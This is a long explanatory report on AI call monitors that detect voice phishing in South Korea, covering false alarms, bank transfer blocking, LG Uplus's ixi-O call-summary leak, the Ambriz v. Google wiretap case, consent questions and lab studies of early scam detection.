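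A new industry standard offers only limited help. On 4 December 2026, South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association adopted a guideline for testing watermarks, hidden marks that a speech generator adds to its output. *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다* (Park Soo-hyung, 2026) explains that the tests show whether software can still find the mark in a noisy or poor-quality recording. A scammer can avoid the mark by using a generator that doesn't add one. The guideline also doesn't measure how often a call monitor catches scams or flags innocent people, although the article's headline calls it a standard for detecting AI voice phishing.

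### From a flag to a blocked transfer

On 31 March 2025 K Bank, an internet bank, announced that it would feed KT's flags into its fraud detection system. Asia Business Daily's *K Bank Prevents Voice Phishing Damage with AI* describes how this works:

1. The customer installs WhoWho and consents to the service.
2. When the monitor flags a call, K Bank automatically receives an alert.
3. K Bank reviews the alert.
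4. The bank temporarily delays or blocks the customer's transfer, or contacts the customer if necessary.

There is a strong case for involving banks because some victims trust the scammer so completely that they ignore a warning on their own phone, and the bank can still stop the transfer. The average victim loses 41 million won, often permanently, whereas a payment delayed by mistake can go through the next day.

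False alarms are more troubling here because KT found them in calls about bills and debts, which lead to legitimate payments. Suppose a lender rings a man about an overdue instalment and says he must pay today. The monitor flags the call, and he opens his banking app to pay. The bank sees a suspicious call followed at once by a transfer, as it would in a real scam. Its check may therefore fail on the same calls as the monitor instead of catching the monitor's mistakes. If the bank blocks the payment, the man misses his deadline, and his lender may charge him for it.

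K Bank hasn't said whether an employee or a program reviews the alert. Either way, the reviewer has the alert and the account history but not the conversation, which stays on the phone. Calling the customer to check works badly, because a scammer may have told the victim to lie to the bank, and a careful customer has good reason to distrust an unexpected caller who says he is from her bank.

At the 1% false positive rate in the table, a bank that delays every flagged customer would delay 111 innocent people for every scam caught. If each scam would have cost 41 million won, the delays are worthwhile overall as long as they do less than about 370,000 won of harm on average. If only one flagged scam in ten would have succeeded, the limit falls to 37,000 won. Most delays probably cost less than that, but a missed house deposit can cost far more, and the customers harmed by delays aren't the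 ones saved from scams. At 90% precision the problem almost disappears, so the missing false positive rate matters more to a bank's customers than the money KT says it has saved.

Consent doesn't make up for that gap. Customers agree in advance, when fraud protection seems to have no downside, and they have no published error rate to help them judge the risk. The caller and the person waiting for the money haven't consented.

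A customer whose payment is held up can tell K Bank that the payment is genuine, but the bank's announcement describes no formal appeal, time limit or compensation. The PIPC mediates disputes over personal information and takes reports of violations. This might help someone whose data KT or the bank had misused, but it is unlikely to get a payment released quickly.

Since November 2026 KT has offered its customers a report with a security score and a record of the risks it has blocked, according to Park Soo-hyung's *KT, 고객 통신 보안 상태 점수로 보여준다* (2026). The record could help a customer dispute a flag. But if it counts false alarms as blocked risks, they will make the service look more useful.

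### More banks, and more kinds of data

In May 2025 KT signed a memorandum with the Korea Federation of Banks to extend the arrangement to other banks. Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025) describes the intended sequence as "detection → account monitoring → withdrawal blocking". Account monitoring goes further than K Bank's original scheme, because the bank may treat a customer as a risk for some time after the call, possibly without her knowledge, rather than just delay one transfer.

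On 29 October 2025 the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, launched a wider platform on which about 130 financial companies share data about voice phishing. The commission's *AI-based Anti-phishing Sharing and Analysis Platform (ASAP) Launched* (2025) lists nine types of data, including suspicious accounts, fake IDs, malicious apps and potential victims whom the police have identified. Flags from call monitors aren't on the list. The commission planned to let telecoms companies and investigators join later, and to seek changes in the law that would give the platform a proper legal basis.

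The commission's earlier plan, *Authorities Propose Plans to Set Up Anti-vishing Platform Using Artificial Intelligence Analytics* (2025), proposed using AI analysis to freeze suspicious accounts preemptively. If the carriers' flags were ever added to the platform's data pool, a mistaken judgement about one conversation could reach 130 companies at once. The plan does not require adding them, but the bank memorandum and the platform have together removed most of the practical obstacles.

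Choi (2026), in *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토*, reports that the PIPC is preparing amendments that would let companies rely less on repeated consent for ordinary personal data but keep separate consent for sensitive data such as biometrics. The separate consent requirement would clearly cover a voiceprint, but it may not cover a flag that only records that a call was suspicious, even though such a flag can do more immediate damage to the customer.

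The government has published more useful figures on a related power, the Financial Intelligence Unit's ability to suspend accounts that scammers use. Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026) reports that the unit received 6,914 reports between 30 June and 21 August 2026 and suspended transactions in 5,018 cases, so more than a quarter of the reports led to no suspension. The equivalent figures for KT and K Bank would be the number of alerts sent, transfers held up and transfers later released as genuine.

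### A regulator that also promotes the service

The PIPC approved the monitors of KT and LG Uplus on 9 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission approved feasibility review*. *KT, LG Uplus get PIPC approval for AI-powered phishing-detection model* (Lee, 2025) reported that the companies had asked for the review themselves. They had good reason to, because under the PIPC's advance review system, a company that follows the agreed safeguards is exempt from penalties under the privacy law.

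Advance review has clear advantages over investigating after the harm, because the regulator can change a design before millions of people use it, as with the decision to match voices only on the phone. The PIPC also checks services after the review. In November 2026 it reported that it had inspected six reviewed services and that all of them had put their safeguards in place (Park Gwang-ha, 2026, *개보위, 사전적정성 검토 서비스 보호조치 이행 점검*).

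But the PIPC also has a stake in the monitor's success. It has presented the project as an example of its pro-innovation AI policy, and on 25 November 2026 it won a presidential award for supporting it. This may make it slow to announce that the monitor disrupts too many honest calls. Still, it has been willing to penalize KT. In July 2026 the PIPC (2026) sanctioned the company over data breaches. The larger gap in oversight is that a privacy review covers what happens to people's data, so a monitor can pass it while flagging the wrong people.

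### Monitors that come with the phone

KT's users have to install an app, but many South Koreans now get a call monitor without looking for one. Under an arrangement by the Ministry of Science and ICT, scam detection has been a basic function of Samsung phones and the three carriers' phone apps since December 2025. Samsung's version analyses calls from unknown numbers on phones running One UI 8.0 or later, and is on by default. The government's announcements describe a programme run with the companies, not a law requiring them to take part. In 2026 the authorities also extended the sandbox exemption for voice matching to Samsung's built-in phone app.

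A default monitor reaches people who would never install WhoWho, but its errors also affect far more calls. The ministry says all four services analyse calls on the phone itself, but it has published no common test of their error rates. A Samsung owner therefore can't tell whether switching to KT's app would mean fewer false alarms or more missed scams.

The government points to falling losses as evidence that its measures work. From October 2025 to July 2026 there were 12,554 voice phishing cases, 39.9% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, and losses fell by 43.2% to 632.4 billion won. It is unclear how much the call monitors contributed. The decline began in October, two months before detection became a basic function. In November the police, carriers and Samsung also began blocking scammers' phone numbers within ten minutes, which had previously taken two or three days. And when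 KT's monitor was new, in the first half of 2025, national losses rose by 98%, according to Asia Business Daily's *I Was Also Confused* (2025). Neither that rise nor the later fall is enough to establish whether the monitor worked.

Samsung's rollout allows a better test, because owners of phones with One UI 8.0 have the monitor by default and owners of phones with older software don't. The police could compare how often people in the two groups lose money to voice phishing, after adjusting for age and income. A full test would also compare complaints about wrongly interrupted calls, to weigh the monitor's errors against any losses it prevents.

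## LG Uplus's ixi-O and the call summaries kept on a server

The carrier LG Uplus launched its calling app ixi-O on 7 November 2024, and LG (2024) advertised it as the first in the world to detect voice phishing with on-device AI. Just over a year later, the app showed strangers summaries of users' calls. A feature separate from the phishing detection produced the summaries, and LG Uplus had also advertised that feature as on-device, although it relied on a server.

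### Detection on the phone

ixi-O started on iPhones, and LG's release of December 2024 counted almost 200,000 downloads in the first month. About two in three users were in their twenties or thirties, and at most 8% were 50 or older.

*Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection*, a case study from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes how ixi-O monitors calls for scams. Like KT's monitor, it transcribes the call and uses a small language model to judge from the transcript whether the call is a scam. The model was trained on anonymised data from real crimes. A separate model, Anti-DeepVoice, checks the sound for signs that software generated the voice.

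The case study gives a detection accuracy of 95% but doesn't explain what LG Uplus measured or on which calls, so the false positive rate is as unclear as KT's.

The number of flags is uncertain too. The same case study gives about 5,500 a month, while a second GSMA case study with the same title gives an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month since November 2024. The second also reports that Anti-DeepVoice detected 5,500 manipulated voices within a month of its launch, which probably explains the difference. The first seems to present that one feature's count as a monthly rate for the whole monitor. GSMA doesn't say which month the count covers.

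GSMA also credits Anti-DeepVoice alone with preventing 290 billion won in losses. If that refers to the 5,500 calls, it comes to about 53 million won per call. The total is also more than two and a half times what all of South Korea lost to voice phishing in an average month of early 2025, though LG Uplus has only about a fifth of the country's mobile customers. Most of those calls can't have been frauds that would otherwise have succeeded.

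### Fifteen hours in December

On 2 December 2025, while LG Uplus was improving the ixi-O service, a technician set up a cache wrongly. A cache keeps copies of recently used data so that a server can answer requests faster. Each copy of private data needs a label that ties it to one customer, because otherwise the server may send it to another. LG Uplus hasn't published the exact mistake, but a labelling fault would explain why the people who saw the summaries had just installed or reinstalled the app, which is when it would request old summaries from the server.

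Asia Business Daily's *"On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure"... LG Uplus 'Iksio' Personal Information Leak (Comprehensive)* reports that from 8 p.m. until 10:59 the next morning, 101 people could see details of 36 customers' calls: the other person's number, the time and a summary of the conversation. Between one and six strangers could see each customer's information. LG Uplus said the exposed data included no financial information, but a summary of a call to a bank or a clinic can reveal a lot even without an account number.

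LG Uplus learned of the fault at 10 a.m. on 3 December from an outside report that other people's summaries were visible, according to Bizhankook's *'The Most Sensitive Personal Information' AI Call Summaries Trigger Security Warning*. Going by the company's own times, it took another hour to end the exposure, although Total Telecom reported that it did so within 30 minutes.

On 6 December LG Uplus reported the leak to the PIPC, the privacy regulator. It contacted the affected customers by phone or text message. The count of 36 leaves out the people on the other end of the calls, though strangers could also read their phone numbers and what they said. LG Uplus hasn't said that it contacted those people.

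The company says it encrypts the summaries it stores. This protects them from a thief who copies the server's disk, but the server evidently sent them to the wrong phones in readable form. Hwang Seok-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Bizhankook that the system lacked double or triple safety nets. One such safety net would have been a check that a summary belonged to the account in use, just before the app displayed it.

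### One app, several data flows

LG Uplus explained on 10 December where each feature runs, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus*. The table combines that explanation with the app's privacy policy at the time.

| Feature | Where it runs | What leaves the phone | How long LG Uplus keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live subtitles** | Phone | No audio | Not applicable |
| **Scam and synthetic-voice detection** | Phone | No audio | Not applicable |
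| **Call summaries** | Server | The transcript | Transcript: deleted after use; summary: up to six months |
| **Research to improve the service** | Servers | Transcripts and summaries | 18 months |
| **Voice search, planned for 2026** | Phone and server | What follows the words "Hey ixi" | Not stated |

LG Uplus said that only the summary feature failed and that detection stayed on the phone. Its statement that no audio left the phone was only partly reassuring, because the phone turned the speech into text and sent the text to the server. The server therefore received nearly everything both people said.

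The privacy policy also seems to conflict with LG Uplus's December explanation that it deleted each transcript as soon as it had made the summary. According to the policy, the company had transferred full transcripts to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft for analysis, with a retention period of 18 months. Both statements can be true if LG Uplus deleted only the copy used for the summary, but a customer who read only the December explanation would have thought that no transcript survived.

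Customers could hardly tell these data flows apart. LG's release of December 2024 listed call summaries and scam detection among the features that ixi-O provided on-device. On 13 November 2025 Choi Yoon-ho, the head of LG Uplus's AI agent group, said that recordings and summaries were stored safely on customers' phones. The privacy policy correctly stated that a server kept the summaries, but a summary looks the same on the screen wherever it is made or stored. The only clue in the app was that old summaries came back after a customer reinstalled it or changed phones, which meant that a copy was stored elsewhere. LG Uplus issued its December statement to correct customers' misunderstandings, but the belief that summaries stayed on the phone matched what the company had told them.

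Each feature therefore needs its own label stating where the model runs, what leaves the phone, who receives it and how long they keep it. A feature should count as on-device only if it works without sending out the conversation or anything made from it, including a transcript or summary. By that standard, ixi-O's subtitles appear to qualify, but its summaries don't.

It is less clear whether scam detection sends data off the phone. The warning appears to need no server, but LG Uplus could hardly count flags every month unless phones or users reported them. GSMA also mentions that LG Uplus and Woori Bank have agreed to share fraud intelligence, but doesn't specify whether this includes ixi-O's flags. K Bank's arrangement with KT does include scam flags from KT.

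### The investigation that concerned something else

Sources differ on whether the leak led to an investigation, partly because LG Uplus was also in trouble over a hacking incident at the time. Bizhankook's *'Beneficiary of Market Share' LG Uplus* reported in early 2026 that the ixi-O leak had not been investigated because its cause and extent were known, but that the PIPC had yet to announce sanctions. Total Telecom quoted the company's promise to cooperate with the authorities "as they review the case". Both accounts can be true if the PIPC was reviewing the leak and the police had not opened a case over it.

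The police were investigating LG Uplus over the hacking incident, in which data leaked from a server that controlled access to the company's other servers. LG Uplus had reinstalled or discarded that server before investigators could examine it fully. Money Today (2026) reported that the PIPC referred the company for investigation on 30 July 2026 over the same conduct. The commission does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty for the ixi-O leak.

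The PIPC approved LG Uplus's scam monitor five months before the leak, but the approval did not protect customers because the information leaked through another feature.

### Summaries stay, and audio joins them

After the leak, LG Uplus said it was testing a model with 2.4 billion parameters that could write the summaries on the phone. It planned to introduce this in the first half of 2026 but does not seem to have done so by August. Park Jun-ho (2026), in *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화*, described six months of server storage as the existing practice that month and mentioned no change.

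Moving the model onto the phone would not have been enough to prevent the leak. LG Uplus kept the summaries on a server so that customers could recover them on a new phone. Summaries written on the phone and backed up the same way could have passed through the same faulty cache. To prevent such a leak, LG Uplus would also have to give up the backup or encrypt it with a key that only the customer holds.

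LG Uplus has begun to collect the original call audio, which it had always said stayed on the phone. Park Jun-ho reports that the company uses these recordings only for training and keeps them on servers in South Korea for 18 months. Customers have to opt in, and those who refuse can still use every feature, but deleting the app doesn't withdraw consent. The company has a good technical reason for the change, since Anti-DeepVoice judges how a voice sounds and transcripts can't improve it. But GSMA's statement that audio remains on the phone "at all times" is no longer true for customers who opt in.

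Normally, both people on a call must consent before their voices are kept on a server. One person's consent is enough if the monitor flagged the call as voice phishing and the user reported it. This exception is understandable, since few scammers would consent. But if the monitor flags an honest debt collector and the user believes the warning and reports the call, the collector's voice could stay on a server for 18 months without their consent.

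The recordings could also make the monitor's mistakes easier to find. LG Uplus collects nine further items with the audio, including whether the monitor detected a synthetic or known criminal voice, which detection model it used and when. Staff could listen to a sample of flagged calls and publish the share that were scams, which they couldn't do when the recordings stayed on customers' phones. The sample would be biased towards calls that users reported, but the result would still be more informative than the unexplained 95% figure.

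LG Uplus and Ericsson, a maker of network equipment, plan to run ixi-O's functions inside the phone network instead of in an app, according to *LG유플러스, 에릭슨과 '익시오' 글로벌 진출 가속화* (Jeong Yong-cheol, 2026). They intend to finish the technical tests by the end of 2026. If scam detection moves to the network too, none of it will run on the phone.

### Testing what each feature sends

An outsider could have discovered before the leak that the summary feature used a server, by recording the phone's network traffic:

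1. Connect the phone to a Wi-Fi network that records its traffic, and measure what the app sends when nobody is calling.
2. Play a scripted ten-minute call with only scam detection switched on.
3. Repeat the call with summaries on, then with each of the other features.
4. Repeat everything with a shorter script. If the uploads shrink with the amount of speech, they probably contain the conversation or text made from it.
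5. Keep recording for several days, because an app can store data and send it later.

Encryption hides the content of the traffic from the tester but not its destination, timing or size. Ten minutes of compressed telephone audio takes up roughly a megabyte, so an audio upload would stand out. A transcript of the same call takes up only tens of kilobytes, which is harder to distinguish from routine data about the app's performance, and a flag could fit into a few bytes. The tester would have to decrypt the traffic to identify a transcript or a flag with confidence, perhaps using a special version of the app from LG Uplus.

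The test also can't show what a server does with the data it receives. Outsiders need other evidence for that, such as attestation and published logs. The test would miss any analysis inside the phone network too, because calls already pass through the carrier's equipment and the phone would send nothing extra.

A traffic test would not have caught the cache error either, since the affected phones were making ordinary requests and the server was returning the wrong responses. LG Uplus could have caught it by creating test accounts with invented summaries, reinstalling the app under other accounts and checking whether any of those summaries appeared.

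A test result holds only for the version and settings tested. Before LG Uplus introduced audio collection, a test should have found no audio leaving the phone, and the same test with the new consent switched on should find some. Testers therefore need to repeat the measurements after every update to the app or its privacy policy. They also need to do so at regular intervals, because a company can change its servers, as LG Uplus did on 2 December, without changing anything the customer can see.

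## Consent of the person on the other end: Ambriz v. Google

LG Uplus normally needs both people's consent before it keeps their voices on a server. A scam monitor also analyses both people's words, but usually only the phone's owner has agreed to it. The other person may be a scammer, or someone from a clinic calling with test results.

US federal law generally allows intercepting a conversation if one participant consents (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). California is one of roughly a dozen states that require everyone's consent. No court appears to have decided whether California's rule covers a monitor that runs entirely on a phone. The closest case is *Ambriz v. Google*, a lawsuit over software that Google runs on its own servers for other companies' call centres.

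### The calls to Verizon

Misael Ambriz called customer service at Verizon, a US phone carrier, several times and spoke to an automated agent and a human one. Verizon used Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to callers itself. When a human employee takes the call, the software transcribes the conversation live and suggests replies. Ambriz alleges that he didn't know Google was doing this and never consented.

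In 2023 he sued in federal court on behalf of himself and other callers, under section 631(a) of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). According to *Google's New AI-Powered Customer Service Tools Spark Back-to-Back Class Action Lawsuits*, the law requires the consent of all parties before anyone taps or reads a communication travelling over a line, wire, cable or instrument. A related suit over calls to the retailer Home Depot seeks $5,000 per violation, Customer Experience Dive reported.

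The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* threw out Ambriz's first complaint in June 2024 but allowed a revised one. The revised complaint also covered calls to Home Depot, the streaming service Hulu and the web company GoDaddy. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss it on 10 February 2025.

### Why capability was enough

Google compared its software to a tape recorder, which a company may use to record its own calls without making the manufacturer an eavesdropper. But a tape recorder's manufacturer never receives the tapes, whereas calls to Verizon passed through Google's software on Google's servers.

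Federal judges in California disagree about when a software vendor counts as an outside listener. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes the two approaches:

- **Extension test:** the vendor is an outsider only if it uses the data for its own purposes. Otherwise it is an extension of the business that hired it.
- **Capability test:** the vendor is an outsider if it could use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

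Lin applied the capability test, which comes from the Northern District of California's *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023). She relied mainly on the wording of section 631(a). One of its clauses prohibits using information from an illegal interception, so the legislature knew how to require use and did so only there. She also considered Google's terms of service. *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws*, by FBT Gibbons, says they let Google use call data for its own purposes if the business client gave permission. Lin thought this made it plausible that Google had the capability. Google replied that it didn't train its models on the calls without that permission, which would have come from Verizon rather than the caller, but this didn't matter under the capability test.

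Lin rejected Google's other defences too. Google argued that the software, not Google, had done the listening, and that software isn't a "person" under the law. Lin answered that Google is a legal person and had acted through its technology. She also found that live transcription could amount to learning the contents of a call "in transit", as section 631(a) requires, and that a smartphone is a telephone instrument.

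The capability test helps callers, who can't see what a vendor does with their data and could rarely prove misuse at the start of a case. Its weakness is breadth, because almost any cloud service could use the data it processes. Lin assumed that the complaint's factual claims were true, as judges do at this stage, and decided only that the case could continue. Aiello therefore overstates the ruling when he writes in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that *Ambriz* "finds liability" in what a technology could do.

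### The case since 2025

Another judge in the same district adopted the capability test in August 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), a woman named Taylor phoned Domino's to order a pizza and gave her card details to an AI system run by ConverseNow, thinking she was talking to an employee.

The same month, a federal appeals court made such cases harder to bring. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit over software that tracked how people used a website, because the plaintiff hadn't shown that it collected anything embarrassing or private. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete harm, and Aiello argues that the mere ability to misuse data may not qualify. This requirement could defeat some claims, but a customer-service call usually reveals more than mouse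 movements do. Plaintiffs can also sue in state court, and Bleicher and Landis point out that the rules on harm there can be less strict.

A claim that survives the early stages can still fail on the evidence. California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) reports that a judge ruled for the pizza chain Papa John's and its call-centre contractor without a trial.

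*Ambriz* remains undecided. By June 2026 the plaintiffs were on their third amended complaint, and Google moved to dismiss it, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The article doesn't name the case, but the product and claims match those in *Ambriz*. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reported that Google filed its final written argument on the motion in September. The court did not appear to have ruled by early December.

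### A model that sends nothing

Applying *Ambriz* to a phone requires analysis because the law isn't settled. South Korea's privacy regulator has approved KT's and LG Uplus's monitors, but it did so under South Korean privacy law, which doesn't determine what a caller in California has to agree to.

California courts don't treat listening to one's own call as wiretapping under section 631(a), so a caller would have to sue the monitor's developer rather than the phone's owner. After *Ambriz*, the developer could not avoid liability by blaming its software. Arguing that the words weren't intercepted in transit wouldn't help much either, since the monitor transcribes them as they arrive, just as Google's call-centre software does. The developer's best defence is that it learns nothing from the call. If no audio, transcript or flag leaves the phone, the developer is in the same position as a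 tape recorder's manufacturer, and the comparison that failed in *Ambriz* is a good one.

The developer has a further defence for text messages, because the phone analyses them after they arrive, when they are arguably no longer in transit. Judges have reached different results on the in-transit requirement. In September 2026 one ruled for Google in a web-tracking case because the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that communications were read in transit, according to MLex's *US judge rules in favor of Google on CIPA claims* (2026). In November another judge accepted such an allegation against a chain of hair-removal clinics that shared data with Google, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*.

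**Does the developer have the capability to use the content?** A developer can't use content it never receives. A plaintiff could argue that the developer still has the capability, because it controls the updates and the next one could upload every transcript. But by that reasoning, every phone maker would be wiretapping every customer, because it could change its ordinary calling app to upload calls. A court would more sensibly ask what the installed version can do and what the developer's terms allow. It would need reliable evidence of which version was on the phone at the time, which outsiders often don't have.

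The phone's owner might be liable under section 632 of CIPA, which prohibits anyone, including a participant, from recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Much would depend on whether a transcript counts as a recording. A few seconds of text in a phone's memory hardly seems like one, but an app that saves the whole transcript exposes its user to a much greater risk of liability.

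The pending case *Chamberlain v. Granola* could show whether capturing a conversation on a participant's own device counts as interception. The lawsuit is about a note-taking program that captures meetings through the microphone and speakers of the user's computer. Other participants see no sign of it unless the user turns on a notice. But Granola allegedly also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models, so a ruling against the company wouldn't necessarily apply to a monitor that sends no data off the device.

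A caller who objected to a phone monitor would also struggle to show harm, because a monitor that keeps no record leaves no evidence of what it processed. In July 2026 a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a suit over Gemini's access to people's email, chats and video meetings, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had actually accessed. They have since amended their complaint. The judge had also refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could switch the features off themselves. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a caller, who has no control over the other person's phone.

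### When a flag or transcript leaves the phone

The developer's position gets weaker as more information leaves the phone. The table, which is again analysis, applies the reasoning in *Ambriz* to a call monitor.

| What leaves the phone | What an outsider learns | How closely it resembles *Ambriz* |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Nothing | Not closely |
| **A flag** | That the call was probably a scam | Partly: a conclusion about the call, but none of its words |
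| **A transcript, to an ordinary server** | Nearly everything both people said | Very closely |
| **A transcript, to a trusted execution environment** | Nothing, if the protection works | Depends on whether the operator could gain access |

A flag is the hardest case because even a one-bit flag summarises what the conversation meant, and section 631(a) covers attempts to learn a communication's "contents or meaning". Sharing the flag would probably violate the clause on use only if the analysis that produced it was already illegal. Still, a developer that collects flags can no longer argue that it learns nothing. A customer who agrees to share flags with a bank, as KT's customers do, can't consent for the caller.

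With a trusted execution environment, attestation could serve as legal evidence, because proof that the operator can't read the data is also evidence that it can't use it. But if the developer's terms still reserved the right to use the conversations, they would repeat the problem that Google's terms caused in *Ambriz*.

### Outside California

In a one-party state, the phone owner's consent is usually enough to make the monitoring lawful. The federal rule makes an exception when someone intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The complaint against Granola relies on this exception and alleges that the program's breaches of California law cancel the user's consent. The argument seems stronger for later use of the data than for the capture, because the exception requires a wrong separate from the interception itself.

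Operating in a state with a looser consent rule gives developers little protection. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to a brokerage that had recorded calls in Georgia, where one person's consent was enough. Software on a phone in Texas can't reliably determine whether a caller is in California, so a developer has to design for the stricter rule or risk violating it.

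Article 5(1) of the European Union's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone "other than users" from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of "the users concerned", with some exceptions. The plural suggests that both people must agree, which is closer to California's rule than to the federal one. But a developer whose monitor sends nothing off the phone could again argue that no outsider is listening. If the monitor sent the transcript to the developer's server, that argument would fail, and the phone owner's consent alone would probably not be enough. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so the answer may differ between countries.

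### What a notice achieves

Under an all-party rule, a caller who hears a clear notice and stays on the line has usually consented. Google now relies on this in the call-centre case, arguing that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon all told callers that outside companies record and help with customer-service calls.

How much a notice must say is disputed. Bleicher and Landis describe *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, in which a woman phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that this didn't tell her an outside AI company was receiving her words and using them for its own purposes. If a court agrees, a beep like the one on Google's phones would be a very weak notice. A spoken sentence such as "Software on this phone is checking the call for fraud" would work much better, but few people would want to begin every call from a stranger that way.

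A notice also has to come early enough. At an earlier stage of *Javier*, as the Northern District of California recounts, the Ninth Circuit accepted that a man who agreed to a website's privacy policy at the end of his visit might not have consented to what the site collected before he agreed. A phone can give notice before a call begins, but the sender of a first text message can't learn about the monitor until the message has arrived. A messaging app could solve this by showing a notice while the sender is typing, if both people use the app.

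The drawback of notice is that it warns scammers. This does no harm if the scammer hangs up, because the victim is then protected before the model has processed any speech. But a scammer may stay on the line and avoid suspicious phrases, or move the victim to an app without a monitor. Scammers make so many calls that they will quickly learn what a beep means, while an honest caller may hear it twice a year and never find out. If all phone makers used the same sound and explained it publicly, more honest callers would understand it.

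### Feeling wiretapped

Even a lawful monitor may feel intrusive to the person who installed it. Park and colleagues, whose prototype call monitor ran on stored audio, studied this with 30 South Koreans aged 19 to 53, who installed the app on their own phones. The app ran its AI models during calls for 15 of them and did nothing for the other 15. Participants didn't know which group they were in. They browsed the web and chatted, watched a video, and played a game, for 20 minutes each. During each activity they took a ten-minute call and rated their satisfaction with the phone.

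In both groups, most people's satisfaction stayed the same during calls. The main exception was heat, which bothered more than half of the people with the models running while they played the game. The researchers concluded that the effect on satisfaction was negligible. But with 15 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly one standard deviation. The result is good evidence against a severe nuisance, but the study could have missed a mild one.

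The researchers then explained that all the analysis would happen on the phone, and interviewed the participants in groups. Five still had privacy concerns. Only one person compared it to wiretapping, saying "if I exaggerate a bit, it might feel like being wiretapped". The paper's title and abstract make this reaction sound firmer and more common than it was.

Five out of 30 is 17%, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. The researchers also recruited people through an online community, so the sample wasn't random. A study of this size can show that some people remain uneasy after an explanation, and suggest why, but it can't show how many.

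Park and colleagues suspect that these participants hadn't fully understood on-device processing, and recommend on-screen messages to explain it. That may help some people, but one participant correctly said that the app only turned speech into text on the phone, and still didn't want to use it. Someone like this may dislike having a machine analyse a private conversation, and a better explanation won't change that. It also isn't unreasonable to suspect that a local app sends something out. The researchers' prototype sent its results to an online database so that they could check the models were running, although those results came only from the stored audio.

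The study used recorded calls, so it doesn't cover how people on the other end feel about being analysed by software they hadn't installed. These people have the least say in the monitoring.

### Agreeing on behalf of a parent

Seventeen of the 30 participants said they would recommend such an app to people they considered vulnerable, such as the elderly, and one offered to install it for their parents. Thirteen were confident that they were too young to be fooled, and five of those said they wouldn't use the app themselves. The study excluded anyone aged 65 or over, so it can't show what the parents would have thought.

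Children have no general right to consent on behalf of an adult parent. If a son secretly turns on a monitor on his mother's phone, neither she nor the caller has agreed, so the law may not protect him even in a state that requires only one party's consent. A power of attorney helps only if it covers the decision, and authority over her bank account doesn't obviously extend to her conversations. Even if she has dementia, he may still need to ask her. A woman who can no longer manage her investments may still understand that her phone will warn her if a caller seems to be a scammer, and know whether she wants that.

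She should decide separately whether anyone else receives the flags. If her son receives them, he may be able to stop a transfer she is determined to make, but he also learns something about her private conversations. Relatives commit some of the financial abuse of older people, so the person who offers to receive the flags isn't always the safest choice.

The simplest way to get meaningful consent is to set up the monitor together. The son can play her a scripted scam call so that she knows what the warning looks and sounds like, and show her how to turn the monitor off. The rehearsal also helps because someone who has never seen the warning may mistake it for a scam, or believe a caller who tells her to ignore it.

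## Experiments on early warning, disguised scams and users' reactions

Rehearsing a scam warning with a parent helps only if the real warning comes before she sends the money and she acts on it. Researchers have tested both conditions in the laboratory, where they know which conversations are scams and can count every missed scam and false alarm. Their results depend heavily on which conversations they chose.

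### Scoring a call from its sound

Most call monitors transcribe speech and then judge the text. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, built a system called StreamFraudNet that works directly from the sound:

1. The system cuts the audio into two-second pieces, and a ready-made speech model turns each piece into numbers that describe it.
2. A much smaller network processes five consecutive pieces in order and gives that ten-second window a fraud score.
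3. The system combines the scores of all the windows so far into one score for the call.
4. Every two seconds, it moves the window along by one piece and updates the call's score.

It was tested on 320 English calls, half of them scams, in which computer voices read out written dialogues. The table shows how often a randomly chosen scam scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless call, where guessing would give 50%.

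| Audio processed | StreamFraudNet | Simpler model using all the audio so far |
|---|---|---|
| **10 seconds** | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| **20 seconds** | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| **40 seconds** | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| **60 seconds** | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Ranking calls by scam risk is easier than deciding when to warn. Ten seconds into a call, StreamFraudNet's F1, an average of precision and recall, was 0.86. If it made both kinds of mistake equally often, it missed about 22 of the 160 scams and flagged about 22 of the 160 harmless calls. On the same assumption, it made five or six mistakes of each kind after a minute. Scams are rare on a real phone, so almost every warning at ten seconds would be wrong.

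The simpler model stayed slightly ahead throughout. It runs the same kind of network over all the audio so far, so it can connect a claim in the first few seconds with a demand a minute later. StreamFraudNet can connect them only through the scores of separate windows. Vo and colleagues concluded that the windows allow frequent updates but don't improve accuracy. At ten seconds, though, the simpler model's lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. Both models learned only from complete calls, and the researchers think that training designed for early prediction could improve the first scores.

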